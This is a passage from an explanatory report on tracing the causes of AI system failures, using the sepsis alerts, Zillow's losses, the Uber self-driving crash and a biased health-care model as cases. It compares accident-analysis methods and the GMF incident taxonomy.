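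The broadest evidence comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which applied DISDE to census and traffic data. The paper examined 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.) A model of taxi journeys lost 16.1 points of accuracy when moved from New York to Bogotá, all of it due to concept shift.

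These results apply mainly to tabular data and to moves between places. When Liu and colleagues applied a 2010 model of health insurance coverage to 2017 data, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of the drop. They also created a covariate shift by changing the mix of ages in data from California, and accuracy fell by 11.2 points with no contribution from concept shift. The 169 pairs are not independent, since many of them involve the same states.

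Missing variables also cause some of the concept shift, as in the employment example. A model that predicts income lost 10.3 points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico. Adding a census variable on English-speaking ability reduced the loss to 2.1 points.

Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in image data, because people usually label an image by looking at it, so the image contains most of what they need to know. In Zhang and colleagues' study of tissue images from five hospitals, covariate shift caused most of the loss in tumor detection. An investigator might therefore suspect the camera first if a retina model fails, and an unrecorded factor first if a loan model fails. This is only a starting point, because a change in the referral threshold would also affect the retina model.

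### Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which is widely used to predict sepsis, after nurses reported getting too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

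Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which explains part of that rise because the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have had an alert, their absence alone would raise the share from 9% to 14%. But their absence can't explain the 410 additional alerts a day, so the patients in the beds or the model's scores for them must also have changed.

This is good evidence that the data changed, but not that the model became less accurate, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. Alerts can become more frequent and more reliable at the same time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and raised no alert for 87.6% of the other patients, so there were about six false alerts for every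 true one. If 10% of patients had sepsis and those two rates stayed the same, the share of patients with an alert would rise from about 14% to 17%, but there would be fewer than two false alerts for every true one.

Later research makes it more plausible that some of the extra alerts in 2020 were correct. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis associated with SARS-CoV-2 in 28.2% of hospital stays by patients who tested positive at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

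The model also had problems before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a study of almost 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. The article presents this as an example of dataset shift and cites a pandemic-related change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But the study's data came from 2018 and 2019, so COVID-19 can't have caused the misses. The change in that relationship would be a concept shift and is a plausible reason for extra false alarms in 2020.

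The decision to pause the alerts didn't depend on settling the cause. Karandeep Singh, one of Wong's co-authors, notes in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. A hospital may reasonably switch off a model because staff can't keep up with the alerts, so an investigator shouldn't treat the switch-off as proof that the model had become less accurate.

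### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, an American property website, used to buy, renovate and resell homes, relying on algorithms to forecast their prices. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing this business and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, in effect blamed a distribution shift, saying that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

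One way to test that explanation is to look at other companies exposed to the same market. Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, reported a gross profit of about $200 million for the same quarter and kept buying homes. A shift that affected the whole market should have hurt both companies, so Opendoor's results weaken the claim that the market alone was to blame. They don't rule it out, because the two companies bought different homes in different places and at different times. The market later hurt Opendoor too. In the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had risen sharply, Opendoor wrote down its homes by more than $500 million.

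Management decisions offer a rival explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had raised its offers earlier that year to buy more homes and catch up with Opendoor. If so, it could have lost money even with accurate forecasts. With the company's records, an investigator could separate the two causes for each home:

loss = (purchase price + costs − forecast resale price) + (forecast resale price − actual resale price)

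Suppose Zillow forecast that a home would resell for $400,000, paid $395,000 for it, spent $20,000 on repairs and fees, and then sold it for $390,000. It lost $25,000. The company could have foreseen $15,000 of that loss when it made the offer, because the purchase price, repairs and fees exceeded the forecast resale price by that amount. Only the remaining $10,000 is forecast error, and a shift in the market is one possible cause of it.

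### What a single incident can establish

Suppose a shift raises a system's error rate from 1% to 3%. In 10,000 new inputs there will be about 300 errors, but about 100 would have occurred without the shift. If the shift didn't prevent any errors, it caused the other 200, but it may be impossible to tell which group a particular error belongs to. An investigator with one crash or one missed diagnosis could estimate about a two-in-three chance that the shift caused it, but only with both error rates, which have to come from other cases.

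A single incident can be more informative if someone can recreate it under both the old and new conditions. The clinic could photograph the same eye with both cameras on the same day. If the model refers the patient every time with the old camera and never with the new one, the difference between the cameras caused that error. For a car crash, recreating the old conditions may be impossible outside a simulator.

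Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't rule out an edge case, since the old camera may also have taken an occasional dark photograph. The investigator still has to compare how often dark photographs occurred before and after the change.

### Choosing a repair

| What changed | Repair | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs became more common | Reweight the old training data to match the new mix | The old data has enough examples of those inputs |
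| New kinds of input appeared | Restrict use, collect and label new examples, then retrain | The new examples cover the whole range of new inputs |
| The share of positive cases changed (label shift) | Adjust the model's probabilities | Positive and negative cases each look the same as before |
| An unrecorded factor changed | Record the factor and retrain with it | The factor is available when the model makes its prediction |
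| The right answer changed | Relabel the data under the new rule and retrain | The date when the new rule took effect |
| A variable's definition or processing changed | Correct the data and leave the model alone | The failure disappears after the correction |

Two experiments by Cai and colleagues illustrate the first two rows. They trained one employment model only on people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy in the general population was 66%. Retraining it with people of all ages raised its accuracy to 73%. They trained another model on data that included all ages but too many young people. Reweighting that data raised the model's accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new records.

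Arithmetic alone may be enough to correct for a label shift. When the share of the eye clinic's patients who need a specialist rises from one in fifty to one in five, the odds rise from 1:49 to 1:4, a factor of 12.25. If the model gives a photograph a 10% probability of needing referral, or odds of 1:9, multiplying those odds by 12.25 gives a probability of about 58%. The clinic can apply this correction to every photograph without retraining the model, provided the model's original probabilities were accurate.

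Retraining a model for everyone can have side effects. Singh and colleagues studied a health insurance coverage model that was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Its AUC in Louisiana was 0.69 before any repair, 0.73 after they retrained it for everyone, and 0.75 after they instead updated it only for the affected subgroup and only for demographic variables. The difference between the two repairs could be due to chance. But for one subgroup, the AUC was 0.42 after the general retraining, which is worse than guessing, and 0.66 after the targeted update. Although both figures are very uncertain, the result is another reason to retest every group after a repair.

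The operator should also consider whether the shift will last. If a hospital had retrained its sepsis model on patients from April 2020, the model would have learned from wards with many COVID-19 patients and little elective surgery. It might have needed another repair once surgical patients returned.

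## Comparing methods for tracing causes into data, engineering and organisations

Tests for edge cases and distribution shifts can show which inputs a system handles badly, but not why an organisation built the system that way or deployed it. Safety researchers have several methods for tracing causes further back, most of which they developed for other industries. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is useful for comparing these methods because the official investigation is detailed and researchers have analysed the crash with eight of them.

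### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and a test operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

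| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and labeled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Labeled her an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Labeled her a bicycle, then predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Labeled her unknown again and planned to steer around her |
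| 1.2 | Labeled her a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |

The car hit a woman at 39 mph as she walked across the road. The software never labeled her a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it discarded its record of her movement. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane.

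In an emergency, the software was designed to delay braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own automatic braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber officials said the two systems were incompatible, according to Streetsblog USA.

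The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported. A camera filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had led to three contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

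On these facts, "edge case" is at best a partial explanation. Uber had chosen to test on urban roads at night, where such a crossing was possible. It was probably uncommon, since the city later counted only 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch of road, which carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles. None of the NTSB's findings points to a distribution shift, and the car was on its second lap of an established test route. The unstable labels may have been edge-case brittleness, but confirming that would take repeated tests. Uber's engineers, however, wrote the rule that discarded the pedestrian's past movement, and training on more pictures of people with bicycles would not have changed it. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

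### Five whys

The simplest method comes from Toyota's factories. An investigator starts with the harm and asks "why?" about five times, until the answer is something an organisation can change. For the Uber crash, one chain might be:

1. Why did the car hit Herzberg? The operator reacted too late.
2. Why? She was watching her phone.
3. Why did nobody stop her? She was alone in the car, and Uber rarely reviewed the recordings.
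4. Why was she alone? Uber had removed the second operator.
5. Why did Uber accept the extra risk? It had no adequate procedure for assessing it.

The chain of causes depends on the first answer. If the investigator begins with "the software predicted Herzberg's path too late", the next answers concern how the software kept changing her label and discarding her history. If they begin with "she was crossing where there was no crosswalk", they may arrive at the city government, which had built a brick path across the median that looked like a walkway and later replaced the bricks with rocks. That second chain would rest partly on a guess, because the NTSB couldn't determine how Herzberg reached the median.

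Five whys needs no special training and may take less than an hour. But a single chain of questions misses whatever the investigator's first answer leaves out. Investigators can address this by running a separate chain for each person or device that could have prevented the harm, and by requiring evidence for every answer. Evidence is especially important for AI failures, where a chain can easily end at "because it was an edge case" after one or two questions.

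### Fault tree analysis

In fault tree analysis, an investigator puts the harmful event at the top of a diagram and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must occur, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The investigator then looks for minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the top event.

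Suppose a test car will hit a pedestrian only if Uber's software, Volvo's automatic braking and the operator all fail to stop it. The minimal cut set then contains three failures. Uber switched off Volvo's braking, which made one of those failures certain and left only two that still had to occur. The NTSB reached the same conclusion without a diagram, finding that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

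A fault tree can also include probabilities, although these can mislead. Suppose the software misses one dangerous crossing in 1,000 and the operator misses one in 100. If the two failures are independent, both occur in one dangerous crossing in 100,000. But an operator who has watched the software drive well for weeks may start looking away. If she now misses half the dangerous crossings, both failures occur in one in 2,000, 50 times as often.

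Stanton, Salmon and colleagues drew a fault tree of the crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019). It has three main branches: Herzberg crossed at an unsuitable place, the automatic braking did not activate, and the operator intervened too late. They used only AND gates because they were describing an event that had already happened.

That choice can hide which repairs would work. In the last 1.2 seconds, the one-second delay and the ban on braking only to soften a collision each prevented the software from braking hard. If Uber had removed either rule, the other would still have prevented hard braking for nearly all of that time. An OR gate shows this, but an investigator who tests one change at a time could wrongly conclude that neither rule mattered.

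A simple calculation suggests that the failure to predict Herzberg's path earlier was more important than the two emergency rules. Without those rules, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because another rule limited how quickly its braking could build up. When the software first labeled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop under Uber's own braking limits. Ignoring any processing delay, it could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly at that point. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, Fortune reported.

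### HFACS

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, is a taxonomy that researchers first developed for aviation. It builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. An investigator assigns each failure to one of four levels, and to a category within it. Stanton and colleagues sorted the Uber crash as follows:

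| Level | Failures in the crash |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator allegedly watched a show; Herzberg did not use the crosswalk |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The median looked like a crossing; Uber switched off Volvo's braking; the software mislabeled Herzberg; she was intoxicated; the operator had conflicting tasks |
| Supervision | Uber gave one operator too many tasks and did not plan for risky behaviour |
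| Organisational influences | Uber failed to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme |

The categories prompt an investigator to look beyond the operator, and they make it easier to compare many accidents. But Arizona's weak oversight has no obvious place in the original version, which lacks the level for governments or regulators that later versions add.

A more important limitation for AI is that HFACS puts the software's mistakes under "technological environment", as part of the background to what people did. An edge case, a distribution shift and a coding error would all go into that category, even though they need different repairs. An investigator could use HFACS to study the people around a system, but would need another method for the system itself.

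### AcciMap

Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in 1997 as part of a theory of how organisations manage risk. An analyst draws a chart with physical equipment at the bottom and government at the top, places each contributing factor at its level, and adds arrows to show which factors influenced others. In the version that Stanton and colleagues used, the analyst first lists everyone who shared responsibility for safety.

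For the Uber crash, they listed 19 such actors and placed 39 decisions, actions and events on eight levels. At the top was the lack of international and national standards for testing automated vehicles. Below that was Arizona's decision to welcome Uber after California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits. Lower levels included the city's design of the median, Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, the operator's eight-hour shifts and the operator's phone use.

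The AcciMap analysis led to 21 possible recommendations across all eight levels. They included proposals that governments require permits, that Uber analyse the operator's workload and put two people in each car, that the city fence off the median, and that drivers put their phones in the glovebox. This range is AcciMap's main advantage over the narrower methods. An investigator who reads only the car's log would have no reason to look into the permit dispute in California.

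AcciMap has no standard list of factors, so its results depend heavily on the analyst. The finished chart can also be hard to read, and its arrows don't show how strong an influence was or what evidence supports it.

No analysis method can correct a mistaken fact. Stanton and colleagues worked from a short preliminary report and news coverage. They wrote that the road had no lighting, and one of their recommendations was to improve it. The NTSB later reported that street lights illuminated the road and that police found five of the six nearby lights working. Stanton and colleagues also wrote that the car had activated the automatic braking and that it failed only because Uber had disabled it. The NTSB's final report describes rules in Uber's software that held off braking, but none of Stanton and colleagues' eight analyses includes them.

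### CAST

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is Nancy Leveson's method for applying her broader accident model, STAMP. The analyst treats safety as a problem of control. Managers control operators with rules and schedules, an operator controls the car with the steering wheel and brakes, and each of them needs feedback to know whether the control is working. An accident means that some control or feedback was missing, wrong or late. The main steps are:

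1. Name the loss, the hazard that led to it and the rule that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, with arrows downwards for control and upwards for feedback.
3. For each controller, ask what it should have done, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor coordination between controllers.
5. Recommend changes.

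Stanton and colleagues found failures at every level of the control structure in the Uber crash. Volvo let Uber disable its braking, state and federal governments had no rules for safe testing, and Uber's training did not stop operators from using phones. They concluded that these were mainly failures of control rather than feedback.

The facts in the NTSB's final report make feedback look more important than that. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not alert the operator for another second. Uber's managers could have seen in the recordings that an operator was using her phone, but they rarely checked them. An earlier alert might have helped this operator a little, while regular checks of the recordings could have changed how all of Uber's operators behaved.

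CAST suits AI systems because a model can appear in the diagram as a controller, with its own inputs and actions, next to the people who train and supervise it. The main drawback is that building the diagram takes time and a good knowledge of the organisation. The method also assumes a hierarchy, whereas Volvo and Uber, for example, were business partners.

### The 2019 comparison of eight methods

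Stanton and colleagues wanted to choose a method for a proposed British agency that would investigate road collisions. Besides the fault tree, HFACS, AcciMap and CAST, they tried four others:

- **Bow-tie** diagrams put the hazard in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.
- **STEP** arranges what each person and device did along a timeline.
- **FRAM** maps the functions of a system and looks for normal variations that combine to cause harm. Of the 13 functions in their FRAM diagram, seven had not worked as safe operation required.
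- **EAST-BL** maps networks of tasks, people and information, and marks where they broke down.

Stanton and colleagues judged the methods by how many of six system levels each one covers, how well it reflects seven principles of accident causation, its methodological quality (including reliability and validity), and its practicality. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six levels. AcciMap reflected six of the seven principles, more than any other method, but could not show how a system drifts from safe to unsafe over time. It tied with the fault tree on methodological quality and came first on practicality, so they recommended it.

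Two of the four tests, the six levels and the seven principles, gave AcciMap an advantage because both come from Rasmussen, whose theory is also the basis of AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues concede that its good result on the principles is perhaps unsurprising. They scored practicality themselves, drawing on their expertise and their experience of analysing the crash. Their scores did not favour EAST-BL, which Stanton helped to create, but a panel of investigators who had not developed or promoted any of the methods would provide better evidence.

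They also found little published information on whether different analysts get the same results with most of these methods, and called for studies to find out.

### Whether analysts agree

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) supplied some of that evidence. Thirty people who worked in safety or related jobs each analysed the Uber crash with AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, and again four weeks later. Each analysis took an hour. The researchers compared everyone's two attempts with each method, but measured agreement between analysts for only ten of the 30 people.

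The researchers gave participants a list of contributing factors for each method, so participants did not have to find the causes, only decide where each factor belonged. With AcciMap, they also drew arrows between factors. With CAST and AcciNet, they assigned each factor to a type of failure.

The main measure of agreement was the Matthews correlation coefficient. Applied to the arrows in two AcciMaps, it uses the number both analysts drew (*B*), the numbers only the first or only the second drew (*F* and *S*), and the number neither drew (*N*):

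agreement = (B × N − F × S) / √[(B + F)(B + S)(N + F)(N + S)]

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. If two analysts each draw 40 arrows among 37 factors and have 11 in common, they agree on about 96% of the 1,332 possible arrows, but only because neither drew most of them. The coefficient is 0.25, which better reflects how little the two charts have in common.

The median score between analysts was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. These scores are weak to moderate, well below the 0.8 that researchers in this field often treat as acceptable. The arrows were the least reliable part of AcciMap. When one analyst drew an arrow, another typically drew the same one only 27% of the time. Analysts weren't much more consistent when they repeated an analysis themselves, with an average score between their two attempts of 0.47 to 0.49 for all three methods.

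CAST's lead over AcciMap is harder to interpret because the tasks were different. CAST users received 17 factors and a finished diagram of the control structure, while AcciMap users received 37 factors and had to draw arrows among them. Some of the difference may come from the easier task rather than the method. An earlier study cited in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also found more overlap with CAST, but it compared only four analyses of a South Korean ferry disaster. The causes analysts identified overlapped by 65% when they used CAST and 38% when they used AcciMap.

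Agreement would probably be even lower in a real investigation. The researchers acknowledge that it would have been lower if participants had built their own control structure, and investigators also have to decide which factors to include. However, few participants had much experience with the methods, so specialists might do better.

An organisation can partly compensate by having two people analyse a failure separately and then compare results. Where they disagree about an arrow or a control, they know which evidence to look for next. People who code AI incidents for public databases also have trouble agreeing.

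### Listing failures in advance

Teams normally carry out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) before anything goes wrong. For each part of a system, they list how it could fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and how anyone would notice it. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to set priorities.

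For Uber's software, one entry might have been "the label of a moving object changes". The software then discards the object's history and predicts its path wrongly. Engineers could detect the problem by replaying drives in which labels changed. Multiplying the scores can rank rare but severe edge cases too low. A very rare failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, while a misread speed-limit sign might score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 and get attention first. A team should therefore review every severe failure, whatever its total.

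Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a version for AI. Their list of failures includes:

- data problems, such as missing values, wrong labels, covariate shift and concept drift
- model problems, such as brittleness, badly calibrated confidence and reliance on misleading shortcuts
- problems with tools, such as timeouts and changed interfaces
- human and organisational problems, such as unclear routes for reporting trouble, excessive trust in automation and poor control of changes.

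They also sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system senses and acts, the conduct of AI agents, and networks and governance. A failure can involve several levels. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part seems to have failed on its own, so a team that examines each part separately could miss the problem. (The levels for agents and networks draw on causal questions specific to systems that act through other software.)

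The Uber crash would also span several levels. The unstable labels belong with technical components, the late alert with the sensing and acting loop, and the lack of oversight with governance. An AI version of FMEA would lead a team to consider all three, but it mostly lists single failures, so the team might not see that the label problem was most dangerous when the operator was alone and Volvo's braking was off.

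After an accident, an FMEA document is useful evidence of which failures the company expected. Investigators can ask what the company did about a failure on the list, or whether the team should have foreseen one that was missing. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk of its software's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. Listing more possible failures would not have been enough if nobody had to act on them.

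### A model that predicted cost instead of need

CAST can be especially useful when the model does exactly what its developers trained it to do. Walsh and Schulker (2025), of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, give an example from health care in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*.

One analysis began with 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and identified seven kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, often because a machine had come too close to something. Others were loss of freedom, income or benefits. None of the losses or hazards was specific to AI, although the decisions that led to them might be.

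They then applied CAST to a single incident. A health system used a model to choose patients for an extra-care programme with limited places. The model gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile entered automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to a doctor for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

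The developers had trained the model on insurance claims to predict a patient's future costs, as a stand-in for medical need. But some groups use less medical care than they need, so their costs are low for how sick they are. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees a doctor whenever necessary and has costs of $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and has costs of $8,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the second patient as needing less help.

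This failure is neither an edge case nor a distribution shift, because the affected patients were not a rare group and the problem did not depend on any change after training. More data of the same kind would have made the model better at predicting cost rather than need. Ordinary tests could also mislead an investigator. If the tests measured errors against cost, the model might look accurate. If they used cost as the label in the training data and need as the label in the hospital, they would show a large concept shift, but it would come entirely from that choice of labels.

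Walsh and Schulker examined each controller's role. The engineers chose to predict cost because they lacked a better measure and knew little about the medical and social context. Administrators approved a model whose workings they couldn't see. Doctors trusted it, and some may have shared its bias. None of them had feedback on how well the model worked in practice. Walsh and Schulker recommend involving medical experts in the design, predicting a direct measure of health instead of cost, publishing anonymised results, and considering other ways to divide work between doctors and the model.

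The proposed measure, the number of active chronic conditions, could have a similar flaw, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. The hospital would need to check it against medical examinations in each group before relying on it.

In this case, researchers had already found the disparity by comparing patients' health with their scores, and CAST then helped explain why so many people had let the fault through. If engineers had replaced the label and changed nothing else, the hospital would still have had no way to notice the next badly chosen label.

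### Whether accidents have root causes

Stanton and colleagues associate the search for a root cause with older theories of accidents as chains of events, like falling dominoes. They argue that collisions never result from a single point of failure, and that reducing them requires changes at every level of the system. A search for one cause also tends to stop early, often at the person closest to the harm, such as the operator in the Uber crash.

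This is a good objection to looking for a single root cause, but a weaker one to the idea that some causes deserve more attention than others. An organisation can't fix 39 factors at once. Monitoring every operator addresses the behaviour of all of them, whereas taking away this operator's phone would have addressed only one person's. Investigators who give up the idea of root causes still need a way to set priorities.

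The NTSB combined the two positions in its report. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber. It also described three of Uber's failings as consequences of an inadequate safety culture, so it treated that culture as a root cause without calling it one.

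A harder problem is that fixing a root cause is supposed to prevent the failure "and others like it", and people can disagree about which failures are alike. If the aim is to prevent crashes by Uber's test cars, the best candidate is probably Uber's risk assessment. If the aim is to prevent crashes by any company's test cars in Arizona, it is the lack of a proper approval process. If the aim is to prevent pedestrian deaths on that stretch of road, it may be the misleading brick path. Each answer can be correct for its own group of accidents, so investigators should name the group they want to prevent before they name a root cause.

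Broad causes such as "safety culture" are also difficult to test. Almost any company looks careless after a death, and an investigator can keep tracing the cause further back, from the culture to competition between companies, then to the lack of regulation. Naming something specific that was missing is better, as the NTSB did when it pointed to Uber's lack of risk assessment, supervision and staff with a background in safety management. Someone can check whether Uber has since added each of these, and whether operators now watch the road more.

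### Choosing a method

For most AI failures, a dated timeline and a fault tree are a sensible start, because building them requires the investigator to work out how the system behaved. If the results point to a decision by people, CAST is a good next step, particularly when a model makes decisions of its own. AcciMap may be the better choice when regulators and several companies were involved. FMEA is most useful before a failure, and as a record to check afterwards. The costs in the table are rough judgments, since they depend on the size of the system and how much evidence is already available.

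| Method | What it shows in the Uber crash | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys | A path from the operator's phone to Uber's lack of risk assessment | Any cause outside the chosen chain | Low: about an hour and no special training |
| Fault tree | Which safeguards failed together, and which repairs would have worked | Links between failures, such as complacency, and the influence of regulators | Moderate: needs technical knowledge of the system |
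| HFACS | Failures by the operator, her supervisors and the company | Differences between data, model and coding faults; regulators in the original version | Moderate: needs training in the categories |
| AcciMap | Factors from the phone up to missing national standards | The strength of each influence; analysts often draw different arrows | Moderate to high: needs evidence from many organisations |
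| CAST | Missing controls and feedback, such as the late alert and unchecked recordings | Influences that don't fit a hierarchy of control | High: needs a detailed diagram of the organisation |
| FMEA | The danger of discarding an object's history, if engineers list it beforehand | Combinations of failures, and rare ones with low scores | High: needs updating whenever the system changes |

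## Recording the cause in an incident classification

After an investigation, someone usually has to fit the findings into a database entry or a report form, and later readers can search only for causes that it has fields for. An engineer looking for past distribution shifts will not find them if the database files them together with edge cases. A regulator who wants to know how often companies deployed systems with known weaknesses needs a field for management decisions. Few existing schemes both separate distribution shifts from edge cases and record management decisions.

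### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, of which Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the most concerned with technical causes. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes GMF as three linked lists of labels. The first list covers what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. The second covers how engineers built it, for example with a particular type of neural network. The third covers technical causes of failure, such as "Concept Drift" or "Distributional Bias". An incident can have several labels from each list.

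Annotators mark a label as "known" if the failure "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and "potential" if it "probably" did, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page. "Known" therefore describes how sure the annotator is and doesn't mean that anyone has inspected the system. Annotators also attach the passage from a news report that supports each label and can add a comment explaining their reasoning, so readers can check both.

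In July 2026 the most common known failure was "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, followed by unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and the risk of generating misinformation (36). Another 24 incidents had "generalization failure" as a potential cause, and 25 had "distributional bias".

These figures cover only part of the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels. If the number of labeled incidents has not grown since, "generalization failure" is a known cause in about 36% of them.

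Many failure labels are less certain than the overall figures suggest. In the first batch of 41 incidents, 49% of all labels were known and 51% potential, but these figures include the goal labels, which Pittaras and McGregor describe as nearly always known. Their averages imply about 304 labels, 49 of them for goals. If all 49 were known, only about 39% of the labels for methods and failures were known.

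### Coding a mistranslation

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the scheme on incident 72. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The coding goes as follows:

1. **Find the goal.** The news reports make it clear that the system's goal was "Translation".
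2. **Look up similar incidents.** The database contains other translation failures, including one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. **Choose the methods.** One report mentions that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks for translation, which supports the label "Neural Network". The example adds "Distributional Learning", drawing on expert knowledge of how such systems work.
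4. **Choose the causes.** A report explains that Arabic has many dialects and is hard to translate. Experts also know that translation models do badly when they have little text to learn from. The example ends with "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

The annotator then must choose "known" or "potential" for each label. The goal and the use of neural networks can be labeled "known" because the reports establish them. Both causes should be labeled "potential" at most, because they are inferred from how translation systems generally behave, not from Facebook's own data.

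"Generalization failure" isn't one of the labels in this example, but an annotator could reasonably add it. The database's GMF page lists the label without defining it. In machine learning, the phrase usually means that a model does worse on new inputs than on the examples it learned from. At least three different histories would fit:

- Facebook's training text resembled its users' posts, but this greeting was rare in both. The failure would be an edge case, and engineers would look for more examples of unusual greetings.
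- Facebook trained the model mostly on formal Arabic, while its users wrote in dialect. The failure would be a distribution shift that existed from the first day, and engineers would need dialect text of every kind.
- The old software translated the greeting correctly, and the new software contained a bug. Engineers would compare the two versions before collecting any data.

The label applies to both of the first two histories, so even an annotator who knows which one is true cannot use it to record the difference. An annotator who has only the news reports could easily apply it to the third as well. To tell the three apart, an investigator would need to know how often the greeting appeared in the training text and in users' posts, and what the old software did with it.

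The other labels don't solve this problem. "Limited Training Data" fits both the edge case and the shift. "Distributional Bias" might mean that the training text misrepresented Facebook's users, or that the model treated some groups worse than others. "Concept Drift" is more specific and roughly matches concept shift, but it would be wrong here because the meaning of "good morning" hasn't changed.

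GMF's designers let annotators add new labels, so annotators could add one for rare inputs and another for changed inputs. Someone would then have to recode the 68 incidents, and most of the news reports probably don't contain enough information to do that.

GMF also does not record organisational causes. Pittaras and McGregor coded the first incidents from the perspective of machine-learning engineers and left other perspectives, such as governance, for later. In incident 72, an investigator would want to know whether anyone who read Arabic had checked the post before the arrest, because that check could have prevented the harm whatever was wrong with the model. Paeth and colleagues mention a related difficulty, that the database includes harms without any technical failure, such as the malicious use of deepfakes.

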